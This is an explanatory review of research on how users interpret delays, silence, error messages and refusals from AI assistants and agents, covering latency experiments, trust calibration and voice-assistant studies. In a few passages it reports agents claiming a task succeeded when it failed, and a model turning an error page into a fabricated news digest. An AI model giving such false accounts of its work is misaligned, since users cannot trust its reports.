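# How users interpret silence, delays and error messages from AI assistants

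## What can a missing, late or failed reply mean, and what is the user trying to judge?

An AI assistant answers requests in text or speech, usually using a large language model. Some assistants, called agents, also carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Both kinds sometimes reply late, return an error, decline or do not reply at all, and the user has to guess why and decide what to do next. Research on how users make these guesses draws on human–computer interaction and on older work about how pilots, ships' crews and factory operators come to trust machines.

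A user asks an agent to move a flight from Thursday to Friday, then sees only a spinning circle for forty seconds. The delay could have several causes.

| What is happening | What the user sees at forty seconds | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is still working | Turning circle | Wait |
| The connection has dropped | Turning circle | Reload, then check the booking |
| The service is overloaded | Turning circle, perhaps an error later | Try again in an hour |
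| A filter has blocked the reply | Turning circle, or a blank reply | Reword the request |
| The airline tool has crashed | Turning circle | Check the booking before any retry |
| The agent has moved the flight to the wrong day | Turning circle, then a confirmation | Open the ticket and undo the change |

The right-hand column varies much more than the middle one, which barely changes. Some wrong guesses also do more harm than others. Someone who waits on a dead connection loses a few minutes, while someone who retries after the agent has already changed the ticket may pay the change fee twice. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of how people cope with these systems, contrasts them with chatbots and warns that an ambiguous request can set off a long chain of actions, some of them irreversible, before the user can work out what went wrong.

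Developers can often tell the causes apart. *Claude API errors*, Anthropic's documentation for programmers who build on its models, lists separate codes for a rate limit, an internal error, a timeout and an overloaded service. Anthropic's standard software kit also retries such failures twice by default, with growing gaps between attempts, so part of a forty-second wait may be failed attempts that the user never sees. An error can also occur after the service has returned a success code and the reply has begun to stream.

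Much of this detail can disappear before it reaches the user. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting ChatGPT Error Messages* describes "Something went wrong" as a general error that may come from a temporary server fault or from the user's own setup. OpenAI's incident notice *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) covers a fault that lasted about ten hours, overnight on 15 April, during which customers may have seen this message. In a thread on the company's forum, *Error “Something went wrong. If this issue persists please contact us”*, a user had seen the same message for three weeks, and a reply attributed it to the user's browser or network. One thread doesn't show how common either cause is. But if the reply was right, users can see the same message whether they need to wait for OpenAI to fix a fault or fix a problem with their own browser or network.

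### From delay to false confirmation

A delay is a wait that ends in a reply, as when the agent answers after forty seconds that the flight now leaves on Friday. Engineers often measure the first part of this wait as time to first token, which runs from sending a request to seeing the first piece of the reply.

Silence is either no reply at all or a wait with no sign that the assistant is working. During such a wait, the user can't know whether a reply will come, and may give up after watching a loading circle for ten minutes. OpenAI advises people whose chat seems to hang to wait 30 to 60 seconds before stopping and regenerating the reply. That rule is workable for chats but poorly suited to agents, whose tasks vary far more in length. A participant in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a study of waiting for agents, thought a task might finish "within five seconds, or like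 an hour".

A user who gets an error message at least knows that something has failed. "The airline's system did not respond, and your ticket is unchanged" gives the user the cause and the state of the booking. A vague error, such as "Something went wrong" on its own, leaves out what failed, why, and what to do about it.

In a refusal, the assistant says that it cannot or will not answer a particular request, as in "I can't change tickets bought through a travel agency." The user then has to judge whether the limit is technical, a matter of policy, or a mistake by the assistant about its own abilities. Users have little information to help them decide. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026), a theoretical paper on why people respond so differently to chatbots, classifies refusals, content policies and unannounced model changes as influences that other people control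 and users do not see.

A disclaimer is a general warning about an assistant's limits, such as a note under the text box that the assistant can make mistakes. The note appears whether or not the Friday booking went through, so the user can't tell from it whether the booking succeeded.

The last case is a confident reply that hides a failure. The agent reports that the user now flies on Friday, but the ticket is still for Thursday. This is a false success, an agent's claim that a task is done when it is not. A confident reply can also be wrong when there was no task to complete. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant in daily use in which a logging bug saved an error page in place of the news a language model was supposed to receive. The model wrote an industry analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts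 AI models), and the system delivered it as a routine digest.

### Visible and silent failures

A failure is visible when the system signals it with an error code or a plain statement, and silent when nothing in the output marks it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, produced both kinds in an experiment by breaking the tools that agents use. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each gave the agent an explicit error, while a corrupted value arrived in the right format with the wrong content.

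An agent can detect the faults that Kraishan calls loud, but the person who asked for the task may never learn of them. An airline's system can return a clear error, and the agent can read it and still send the user a confirmation. Wu's false digest began this way, when one layer returned an explicit error page and the next produced a fluent article. The user can see a failure only if the last layer reports it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, uses the term "limited visibility" for the wider condition in which users cannot tell what an agent is doing, has done or plans to do next.

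### Trust and reliance

A user who wonders why nothing has appeared may also be judging whether to rely on the agent for this ticket. Much of the vocabulary for this judgement comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written with autopilots and industrial control in mind. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, which can be a machine or a person, will help someone reach a goal in a situation "characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is what the person then does. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because workload, shortage of time and confidence in one's own abilities also affect it. A traveller whose taxi is waiting may take the agent's word without trusting it much.

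Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The flight case involves all three. Users learn mostly about performance from a timeout. A refusal also bears on purpose, since the user may wonder whose interests the rule protects. When a wait is unexplained, the user has to decide which of the three it reflects.

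Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is an action, not a feeling. Lee and See give older examples of both errors. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. With agents, a user may overrely without doing anything, for example by never checking a booking the agent made.

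Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability in the case at hand. This definition combines several of Lee and See's terms. They define calibration more narrowly, as the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes high capability from low, and specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment rather than the whole system. A user with well-calibrated trust might let the agent search for flights unsupervised but check every payment, and check more carefully still after an odd pause if such pauses really do accompany faults.

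A rise in a trust rating is therefore not necessarily good. Suppose an agent handles 100 rebookings and gets 80 right.

| User | Right changes accepted (of 80) | Wrong changes accepted (of 20) | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70% without regard to quality | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Accepts 90% without regard to quality | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Can usually tell right from wrong | 72 | 2 | 74 |

A friendlier waiting message might move a user from the top row to the middle one, which would probably count as a success on a trust questionnaire. Underreliance would fall from 24 cases to 8, but overreliance would rise from 14 to 18. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong ticket does compared with a needless check. The user in the bottom row accepts fewer changes than the one in the middle, so may well look less trusting, but accepts just as many right ones and hardly any wrong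 ones. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that draws on 106 earlier studies, cites research that likewise recommends designing for calibrated trust rather than maximum trust.

### Do people treat a computer's pause like a person's?

Between people, a pause before an answer can suggest thought, reluctance or offence. In the 1990s, Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued, often under the name "Computers Are Social Actors", that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while denying that a machine deserves such treatment. If they were right, people may interpret a computer's pause in the same way.

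Their best-known test concerned politeness. Students took a lesson and a quiz on a computer that praised its own teaching, then rated the computer either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. With ten students per condition, the ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if the students did not want to criticise the computer directly. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found an average rating of 5.7 in both conditions.

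The replication is much larger, and it is strong evidence against the claim that the response is automatic for everyone and every machine. Heyselaar suggests that the effect applies to technology that is still new. Heyselaar also raises the possibility that participants now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite in both rooms. Both averages are close to the original "same machine" score, which would fit that explanation, but comparing students three decades apart is weak evidence.

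Chatbots are a different case because they converse. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the effect should still hold for them, since they are newer and give richer social cues than a desktop computer, but it does not test this. Fabes and colleagues add that the original experiments mostly involved single sessions with fixed-rule machines, while today's assistants may remember a user for months. Some models take longer when they do more computation, so a user who interprets a long wait as effort may simply be reasoning correctly about the software, without applying a social rule.

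### Ratings, experiments and logs

Evidence about users comes in three main forms, which can disagree. Ratings record what people report, such as how much they trust an assistant, how useful a reply seemed and how annoying the wait was. They are the direct way to learn how someone interpreted a silence, but a poor guide to what that person will do. In the latency experiment in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), longer waits changed ratings of the replies while logged behaviour stayed much the same. Zhu and colleagues also cite a study in which the preferences people stated at the start of a session often differed from their later behaviour.

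Experiments measure reliance more directly, because the researcher knows which outputs are wrong and can count how many people accept them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 participants six factual questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. A browser extension recorded which pages participants visited to check the answers, because earlier work had depended on people's own noisy accounts of whether they checked. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked participants' gaze and clicks as they worked with a coding agent that produced correct code, a visible failure or a silent defect. Random assignment lets such studies separate the effect of a message or a delay from the habits of the people who encounter it. However, the stakes are low. Yazan's participants earned £0.10 a question and did not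 risk a serious practical consequence, such as missing a flight, if they accepted a wrong answer.

Logs and incident records of real use involve real stakes and long time spans, and can capture events that no experimenter would think to stage. Wu's record covers 22 incidents over eight weeks, with silent periods from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures. But the record covers only one system with one human operator, and the people who ran the system also classified its faults. As Wu acknowledges, it also omits any failure that was still silent when the study closed. Public databases have the same gap on a larger scale. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that reports involving overreliance had grown over the past decade, but the database includes only incidents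 that somebody noticed and wrote up. Logs of ordinary use also seldom show why users acted as they did. A user who closes the window after forty seconds may have concluded that the agent had crashed, or may have been interrupted.

Tests like Kraishan's measure how often a model treats a bad tool result as a problem. No users take part, so the tests don't show how a person would interpret the message that follows.

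## When does a delay look like careful thought, and when does it look like a fault?

For decades, designers treated a computer's delay purely as a problem and tried to work out how much of it people would tolerate. In 1968, Robert Miller suggested that a pause of roughly four seconds in a conversational exchange with a computer could break a person's train of thought. Usability guidance later settled on three thresholds, which appear in Jakob Nielsen's 1994 textbook *Usability Engineering*. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's flow of thought, and after about ten seconds attention drifts.

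Tan and colleagues, who review this history, treat the numbers as rough ranges, not exact cut-offs. Tolerance for delay also depends on the activity. Someone dragging an icon needs feedback within 0.2 seconds, while someone in a conversation can accept a pause. People searching the web expect near-instant results, so they notice a delay of about a second and prefer the faster page even when its content is identical.

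These thresholds concern how long people can wait before they lose their train of thought. People also draw conclusions about an answer from how long it took, and here a delay can help. Psychologists describe an effort heuristic, in which people judge something's quality by how much effort seems to have gone into it. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) recounts a 2004 experiment in which Justin Kruger and colleagues showed people two paintings by the same artist. Some participants heard that the first had taken 18 hours and the second 4, and others heard the reverse. Participants gave better ratings to whichever painting they had heard took longer.

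To apply the heuristic to an assistant, a user must infer that the wait means the system is working hard and that hard work means a better answer. They can reject either inference. Someone who blames the wifi for the wait doesn't make the first, while someone who thinks the question was trivial may make the first but still not expect a better answer.

### Waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds

Tan and colleagues tested this with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They recruited US adults who used AI assistants at least once a month and randomly assigned each one a wait of 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of every reply. About half did three creation tasks, such as writing a slogan, and the rest did three advice tasks, such as improving an email to a friend who wants to leave marketing and become an artist. A pulsing cursor showed that a reply was pending. The server held the reply back until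 the wait was over, then released it at a steady 25 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

After the third task, the 240 participants in the final sample rated the replies on seven 7-point scales. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness was highest at 9 seconds, averaging 6.44 against 6.19 at 2 seconds, and the 20-second group did not differ reliably from either of the others. All three groups rated the replies highly, and the difference in thoughtfulness was small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Testing seven ratings also raises the chance of a false positive. A standard correction lowers the significance threshold to about .007, which thoughtfulness just about meets (p = .007) and usefulness doesn't (p = .028). The evidence that usefulness peaks at 9 seconds is therefore much weaker than the evidence on thoughtfulness.

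The delay had no detectable effect on how people used the assistant. Participants sent an average of 6.2 prompts in creation tasks and 5.1 in advice tasks, regardless of the delay. They also copied, pasted and restarted chats at similar rates, and reported similar workloads.

Ratings of trustworthiness didn't differ significantly either, with averages between 5.80 and 6.19 across conditions. Tan and colleagues sized the experiment to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small effect on trust. OddsArena's *The Paradox of Speed* nevertheless carried the subtitle "Why Slower AI Chatbots Win User Trust". WSN, New York University's student newspaper, reported that participants found slower replies more "intelligent", though nobody had asked them to rate intelligence. It also said the output was identical across conditions, but participants wrote their own prompts and so read different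 replies from the same model.

Of the 240 participants, 140 said they had noticed a delay, and only they explained how they had interpreted it. Coders sorted the answers into themes, and one answer could fall under several.

| What participants said about the delay | Number | Share of the 140 | Share of all 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It made little or no difference | 63 | 45% | 26% |
| The AI was thinking or processing | 43 | 31% | 18% |
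| Something might be wrong with the system or connection | 20 | 14% | 8% |

The first interpretation was especially common at 2 seconds, and the second, that the assistant was thinking carefully, at longer waits. Suspicion of a fault was most common at 20 seconds and in advice tasks, where one participant wrote that the response time "made me question if my internet cut off". So a 20-second wait looked like thought to some people and like a fault to others, even with the same model and the same cursor. People may also have been more likely to mention careful thought because the question listed thoughtfulness among the qualities that the delay might have affected.

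Tan and colleagues excluded 103 of the 343 people who finished. A server fault left 34 without a usable log, and another 6 withdrew consent, failed an attention check or rushed. The other 63 had a typical wait more than 20% over the assigned time. This last rule allows an overrun of 0.4 seconds in the shortest condition and 4 seconds in the longest, so it may have removed different sorts of people from different groups. The final groups were almost equal in size (79, 80 and 81), which is mildly reassuring.

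### Pauses in spoken conversation

Longer waits lowered people's opinions of voice agents. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025) had 54 university participants talk freely with nine virtual-reality characters, including a hotel receptionist, a shop manager and a museum volunteer. A language model wrote the characters' lines. The voice began 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the participant stopped talking, and every participant experienced all three delays.

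When nothing filled the wait, participants rated the characters as less competent if they took 6.5 seconds to answer rather than 1.5. Participants also felt less engaged and more awkward with the longer delay, and were less willing to talk to the character again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character that answered after 1.5 seconds as their favourite of the nine, and 33 chose one that took 6.5 seconds as their least favourite. About 18 would be expected by chance in each case.

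Maslych and colleagues conclude that delays above 4 seconds degrade the experience and advise designers to stay below that. This threshold is approximate, because they tested only three delays, and rated competence differed reliably only between the shortest and the longest. The competence question also combined several qualities, asking whether the agent was "reliable, competent, and interactive". A character that stands silent for 6.5 seconds is less interactive almost by definition, so part of the drop in ratings may have little to do with perceived ability.

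The experiment also compared ways of filling the wait. One used a loading icon that turned above the character's head while a processing sound played. In another, the character adopted a thinking pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see...". The spoken fillers made the agents seem quicker at 4 and 6.5 seconds, but they did not reliably improve ratings of competence, engagement or anything else at any single delay. The icon and sound had no significant effect on any rating, and two participants thought the system had failed when they first saw the icon. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the spoken fillers first for future systems, and people were more willing to use the slowest agents when those agents used fillers.

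According to earlier research that Maslych and colleagues review, a bare filler such as "uh" can make a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, whereas "let me think" with a matching gesture can soften the effect of a delay without this drawback. People waiting for a typed reply from another person prefer a typing indicator to a blank space, but under time pressure they get frustrated even when they can see the indicator.

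### Slow algorithms and slow colleagues

Efendić and colleagues also found a penalty for slowness in text. They ran seven studies with 1,928 participants, some of whom had to imagine situations such as forecasting sales for a consumer goods company. The forecast came from either a colleague or a statistical algorithm called StatCast, and the text said it arrived "immediately" or "after a long pause". In the third study, with 486 people, the average accuracy ratings out of 7 were as follows.

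| Who made the forecast | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | 3.34 | 4.85 |
| Algorithm | 4.91 | 4.69 |

Slowness helped the colleague a great deal and hurt the algorithm a little. Participants made the heuristic's first inference, that a slow forecast had taken more effort, in both cases. They made the second, that more effort meant greater accuracy, only for the colleague. For the algorithm, perceived effort was unrelated to perceived accuracy.

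Efendić and colleagues attribute this to how difficult people expect a task to be. About 81% of participants said forecasting sales was difficult for a person, and 79% said it was easy for an algorithm. On this account, visible effort doesn't make an answer seem better when the task seems easy. To test the idea, the researchers told two further groups of 100 people that some forecasts were easy, with nine or ten pieces of information available, and others very difficult, with only one or two. For difficult forecasts, slow answers seemed more accurate. For easy ones, slow answers seemed less accurate in one group and made no difference in the other. Slowness still helped human colleagues more than algorithms, so difficulty is probably only part of the explanation.

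People also favoured fast predictions when a little money was at stake. In the last study, 200 people saw an algorithm's predictions for real football matches, each labelled with a response time of roughly 1 to 3 seconds or 11 to 13 seconds. They each picked three predictions and earned £0.05 for each that came true. Of the 600 picks, 381 (63.5%) were fast. Americans, who knew less about the English league, chose fast predictions more often than Britons did (67.6% against 59.3%), which suggests that people rely on speed more when they can't judge the prediction itself.

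These participants read about delays rather than experiencing them. A label such as "after a long pause" also draws attention to the wait, which a real nine-second wait may not do, since a third of Tan's participants at that length didn't report noticing any delay. In a supplementary study, Efendić and colleagues found no such penalty for an algorithm of average expertise, which people judged more accurate when it was slow.

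Tan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, for two claims. The first is that people can judge slow algorithmic advice to be more accurate or trustworthy, which contradicts the penalty for slowness reported by Efendić and colleagues. The second is that a well-framed delay can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. This claim is compatible with the penalty and matters more for overreliance, because someone who uses the wait to form their own view may end up trusting good advice more and bad advice less.

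### Chatbot experience and explained waits

Perhaps people differ because they have learned to expect different speeds. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022) had 202 students ask a chatbot whether a different mobile phone plan would save them money. The chatbot answered either in 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, as fast as the network allowed, or after 2.3 seconds on average. The students then rated social presence, the sense of warm, human contact, out of 7.

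| Participants | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| Had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

The delay raised the sense of contact (social presence) for novices and lowered it for experienced users. The two groups reacted almost identically to the delayed chatbot and differed mainly in their reactions to the instant one. Gnewuch and colleagues think that novices compared the chatbot with people, who need time to type, while experienced users compared it with other chatbots, which at the time usually answered at once. They did not measure these expectations or ask participants how they interpreted the delay. They also could not assign experience at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Their statistical model links the delay to intentions to use the chatbot through social presence, but the average intentions barely changed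 (from 4.20 to 4.34 for novices and from 4.66 to 4.58 for experienced users).

If the trouble is that users have to guess why they are waiting, telling them the reason might help. In *Explaining the Wait*, Zhang, Tsiakas and Schneegass (2024) showed 194 people a video of someone asking a chatbot about astronomy. The chatbot replied either almost instantly or after a delay that grew with the length and complexity of the answer, reaching nearly four seconds for a description of a supernova. In half the videos, it also gave a reason. The instant version said it was searching its knowledge base, and the delayed version said it was generating the answer with its "latest AI model".

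The explanations raised average trust in the instant chatbot from 5.58 to 6.04 out of 7, but trust in the delayed chatbot barely changed (5.91 to 5.81). Tan and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a line such as "Analyzing your request..." during a pause increases trust, but trust rose only when there was practically no pause. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people already expect a generative chatbot to take a moment, and that the instant reply needed explaining. Without explanations, the delayed chatbot scored higher on trust than the instant one, but this is weak evidence that delay builds trust, because the result relies on a one-sided test (p = .044) and the usual two-sided test would give roughly .09. Participants also watched someone else's conversation, and on average they rated even the delayed replies as fairly fast.

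### Why do the results conflict?

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison isolates the cause.

| Study | How people met the wait | Seconds | Effect of a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Typed chat | 2, 9, 20 | Replies seem more thoughtful; no significant change in trust |
| Maslych and colleagues | Spoken chat in virtual reality | 1.5, 4, 6.5 | Agent seems less competent |
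| Gnewuch and colleagues | Typed chat | About 0.3 or 2.3 | More human contact for novices, less for experienced users |
| Zhang and colleagues | Video of a typed chat | About 0.3, or up to about 4 | No significant change in trust overall |
| Efendić and colleagues | Written description | Mostly just "fast" or "slow" | Algorithm seems less accurate, colleague more accurate |

**Speech or text.** In spoken conversation, people usually answer each other in under a second, and a silence of more than four seconds can suggest that communication has broken down. Typed chat has no such rhythm. This difference would explain why Maslych's participants rated agents lower after a 6.5-second delay while Tan's gave higher ratings after 9 seconds. It can't explain the penalty for delay that Efendić and colleagues found in text. None of these studies tested the same task in both speech and text, and the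 voice agents also had bodies that stood idle during the wait, which may have affected the ratings.

**Expected difficulty** has the best support, because Efendić and colleagues changed the stated difficulty and the effect of slowness changed with it. It also fits the other results fairly well. People expect drafting an article to take effort, but taking 6.5 seconds to reply to a greeting makes a hotel receptionist look broken. Tan and colleagues found no sign that the effect of delay differed between creation and advice tasks, but both were open-ended and neither was trivial. A proper test would have people wait for a live assistant to answer questions they know are easy or hard.

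**Experience.** Prior use of chatbots can't alone explain the conflict, since all of Tan's participants used AI assistants regularly and still rated the slower replies as more thoughtful. The kind of chatbot people are used to may matter more than how much experience they have. The students in Gnewuch's study had used chatbots that answered from a script, while regular ChatGPT users have seen replies take time to generate. If so, the effect could change again as models speed up, or as people get used to models that spend longer on harder questions. People can also come to view a slow system less favorably with repeated use. In one of the Efendić studies, the gap between fast and slow widened from 0.44 to 0.78 points over 12 football predictions.

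**Indicators on the screen.** Tan's pulsing cursor might have kept some people from suspecting a fault by showing that the system was still working. This is a guess, because every participant saw the cursor. In studies that did vary what people saw, the loading icon did little to help the slow voice agents, and the explanations did little to help the delayed chatbot. Both were generic, though, and did not report actual progress, such as an agent having found three flights.

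The researchers also asked different questions. A reply can seem thoughtful without the system seeming reliable, and Tan's participants apparently judged the two separately. Being able to compare slow agents with fast ones may matter too, since each of Tan's participants experienced only one speed, while each of Maslych's experienced three.

Most likely, an ordinary user sees a delay as thought when it is no longer than the task seems to deserve, and starts to see it as a fault when it runs longer. This is plausible, but no one has tested it directly with a modern assistant. All these waits also ended in a reply, and getting a good answer may have affected how people remembered the wait.

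### Should designers add delay on purpose?

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing or research tools might deliberately delay replies. They base this on positive friction, the idea that small, intentional slowdowns can interrupt automatic acceptance and make people think. Someone who pastes in a fluent answer the moment it appears won't catch its mistakes. Tan told WSN that it is "not good" when responses come so fast that people don't read them.

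Their own experiment gives little support for this hope. It did not test whether people who waited longer caught more errors. Only 5 of the 140 people who noticed a delay described using the time, for instance to plan the next question, and all 5 were in the 9-second groups. The earlier work they cite, including Park's, is better evidence because well-framed delays there helped people tell good advice from bad.

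The objection to added delay is that it deceives users. Someone who assumes that a nine-second wait means nine seconds of work is mistaken, as the designer intended, and can't check. Tan and colleagues cite a 2025 taxonomy of manipulative designs by Yike Shi and colleagues, which calls this "performative deliberation". Tan told WSN that a designer who wanted a model to seem more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Novices may be the most vulnerable, because they know less about the subject and have fewer other ways to judge the answer.

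Designers sometimes mislead users to make them more comfortable. Gnewuch and colleagues report that the airline Lufthansa slowed down its chatbot, Mildred, after customers complained about its instant replies. That seems fairly harmless when the only effect is a more natural conversation. It is harder to defend when the delay changes how much people believe the system. In *A system's response time and its psychological consequences*, Efendić proposes that managers calibrate the response time of algorithmic predictions so that staff trust them more, since these predictions tend to be more accurate.

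A system's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular prediction is right. If every answer arrives after the same delay, or with none, the timing raises trust in right and wrong answers equally. This leads to overreliance, as the friendlier waiting message does in the rebooking example. Timing can improve calibration only if it prompts people to check the answer, or if the length of the delay reflects something real, such as how hard the question was.

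One compromise is to tell users when a delay is deliberate. Tan and colleagues want users to have some insight into the pacing, or control over it, and Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn’t Always Perceived as Better* raises the question of whether users should know when designers manage the timing. But a message about timing can also mislead. The chatbot in Zhang's videos did not search a knowledge base or run a new model, because the researchers had loaded the answers in advance, yet the false explanation still raised trust in the instant version. A more honest option, which Tan and colleagues suggest for learning tools, is to use the pause to ask the user a question such as "What would you expect the answer to include?" This gives the user something to think about without implying that the system is still working on the answer.

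Padding response times also makes real faults harder to spot. An unusually long wait is one of the few early signs that a connection has dropped or a tool has stalled. If an assistant that could answer in two seconds always takes nine, its users have to wait well past nine before anything looks wrong.

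## What do people conclude when an assistant says nothing?

In conversation, silence usually suggests trouble, such as a question the other person didn't hear or an answer they would rather not give, but silence from a smoke alarm suggests that all is well. AI assistants now both converse with users and monitor things for them. Someone might ask an agent to rebook a flight and wait for the reply, then ask it to watch the new flight and send a message only if the departure time changes. An hour of silence would be worrying in the first case and reassuring in the second.

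### Gaps in conversation

People answer each other quickly. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared the timing of replies in ten languages, some spoken in small indigenous communities and others worldwide. Speakers of all ten kept gaps short and avoided talking over each other. According to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, replies to yes-or-no questions began on average 208 milliseconds after the question ended, with language averages ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. The review *Human turn-taking development* cites a later analysis of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

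A pause of even a second stands out in conversation, and people draw conclusions from it. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* (Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson, 2015) quotes a speaker who asks whether a place has a good cook, hears nothing for 1.7 seconds and then asks, "Nothing special?" The speaker guessed correctly that the pause meant "no" and reworded the question to make that answer easier to give.

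A pause isn't always a reliable sign that a reply will be unwelcome. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, examined 195 responses in telephone calls, such as acceptances and rejections. They found that unwelcome responses were clearly more common than welcome ones only after gaps of 700 milliseconds or more.

Bögels and colleagues tested whether a pause changes what listeners expect. They recorded the brain activity of 32 Dutch speakers listening to requests, offers, proposals and invitations from real phone calls. The researchers had spliced in a "yes" or a "no" after either 300 or 1,000 milliseconds. After the shorter pause, "no" produced a stronger N400 than "yes". The N400 is a brain response that tends to grow when a word doesn't fit what came before. After the longer pause, this difference disappeared. The longer pause apparently made a "no" less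 surprising, but it didn't make a "yes" more surprising than a "no", so people seem to prepare for a refusal during a silence without being sure of it.

What counts as a long pause also varies between communities. *Expanded transition spaces*, a study of the Australian Aboriginal language Garrwa, cites earlier work in which about half the silences in conversation lasted more than 0.9 seconds. A voice assistant's pauses may therefore need different timings to feel natural to different users.

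### Silence from voice assistants

A voice assistant breaks the rhythm of conversation whenever it needs time to process a request. Yankelovich, Levow and Marx (1995), in *Designing SpeechActs*, ran into this problem with an experimental system that let people use email, calendars, weather reports and stock quotes by phone. In their usability study, 14 participants, including three of the system's developers, worked through 22 tasks in a mock hotel room. Participants struggled with what the researchers called "ambiguous silence", which could mean either that the system was working on what they had said or that it hadn't heard them. The researchers planned to add a sound that would play while the system was busy, so that silence would always mean it was waiting for the user.

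Levow (1997), in *Making Sense of Silence in Speech User Interfaces*, listed seven possible reasons for a system's silence. The system might be listening for the end of a sentence, recognising the words, interpreting them, carrying out the request, pausing partway through its reply or waiting for the user to speak. It might also have crashed. Many systems of the time waited for a full second of silence before processing a sentence. With one of them, even a very experienced user could expect an average delay of 2.6 seconds, and some delays exceeded 6 seconds. By comparison, 95% of the gaps between turns in phone calls between people are shorter than a second.

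Users often repeated themselves when the system was silent, which could make things worse. If the system was still listening, it received the sentence twice and usually failed to recognise the combined input. If it had already started processing, it might treat the repeat as a second request and answer both. In a system that allowed interruptions, each repeat could cancel the work in progress, so a user who kept asking might never get an answer. These speech recognisers are long obsolete, but an AI agent can also act twice on a repeated request.

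Later studies found similar habits in people's homes. For *Voice Interfaces in Everyday Life*, Porcheron, Fischer and colleagues (2018) gave five households an Amazon Echo for a month and collected more than six hours of recordings. At one family dinner, the father asked the device to start a music quiz and got five seconds of silence. The daughter said, "She didn't like that," and the father wondered whether he had the game's name wrong. The family tried again with different wording and pronunciation. After a 4.5-second silence, the daughter repeated her remark.

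The Echo usually took at least a second to respond, and people routinely stayed quiet while they waited. They seemed to allow it more time than they would a person, then treated a longer silence as a failure. The published extracts all come from one family, about a week after it got the Echo, so they are better evidence of how people reason about silence than of how often they reach a particular conclusion.

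*Why Doesn't It Work?* (Cheng, Yen and colleagues, 2018) reports a more severe test, which happened by accident. The researchers gave 14 families a tablet with a game in which children aged 3 to 5 had to say "quack" to a cartoon duck. The study's recording software took over the microphone, so the game couldn't hear the children at all. In 107 recordings, the children responded as follows.

| What the child did | Share of recordings |
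|---|---|
| Repeated the word | 79% |
| Changed volume | 63% |
| Changed the word or its pronunciation | 34% |
| Gave up | 17% (18 recordings) |
| Asked a parent to take over | 6% (6 recordings) |

Few of the children gave up, possibly because the game kept prompting them to "say quack out loud". They ignored only two of its 91 prompts, even after many failed attempts.

Parents were more interested in who was to blame. They tended to start by coaching the child, and one asked, "Why can't you say it?" Then they tried quacking themselves, ran out of ideas and sometimes declared the game broken. They often went back and forth between these stages. Only the parents suggested a technical cause, such as the microphone. A silent assistant can lead people to correct a user who has done nothing wrong.

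Giving up on a request may affect users' satisfaction more than having to try again. Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022), in *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, followed nine families for five weeks as they used Amazon's voice assistant for the first time. Users who abandoned more failed requests were less satisfied, while the number of failed requests they eventually got to work had no detectable effect. Both adults and children repeated themselves less as the weeks went on. The study covered all kinds of communication breakdown, so these results may not hold for silence in particular.

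### Does thirty seconds of silence mean failure?

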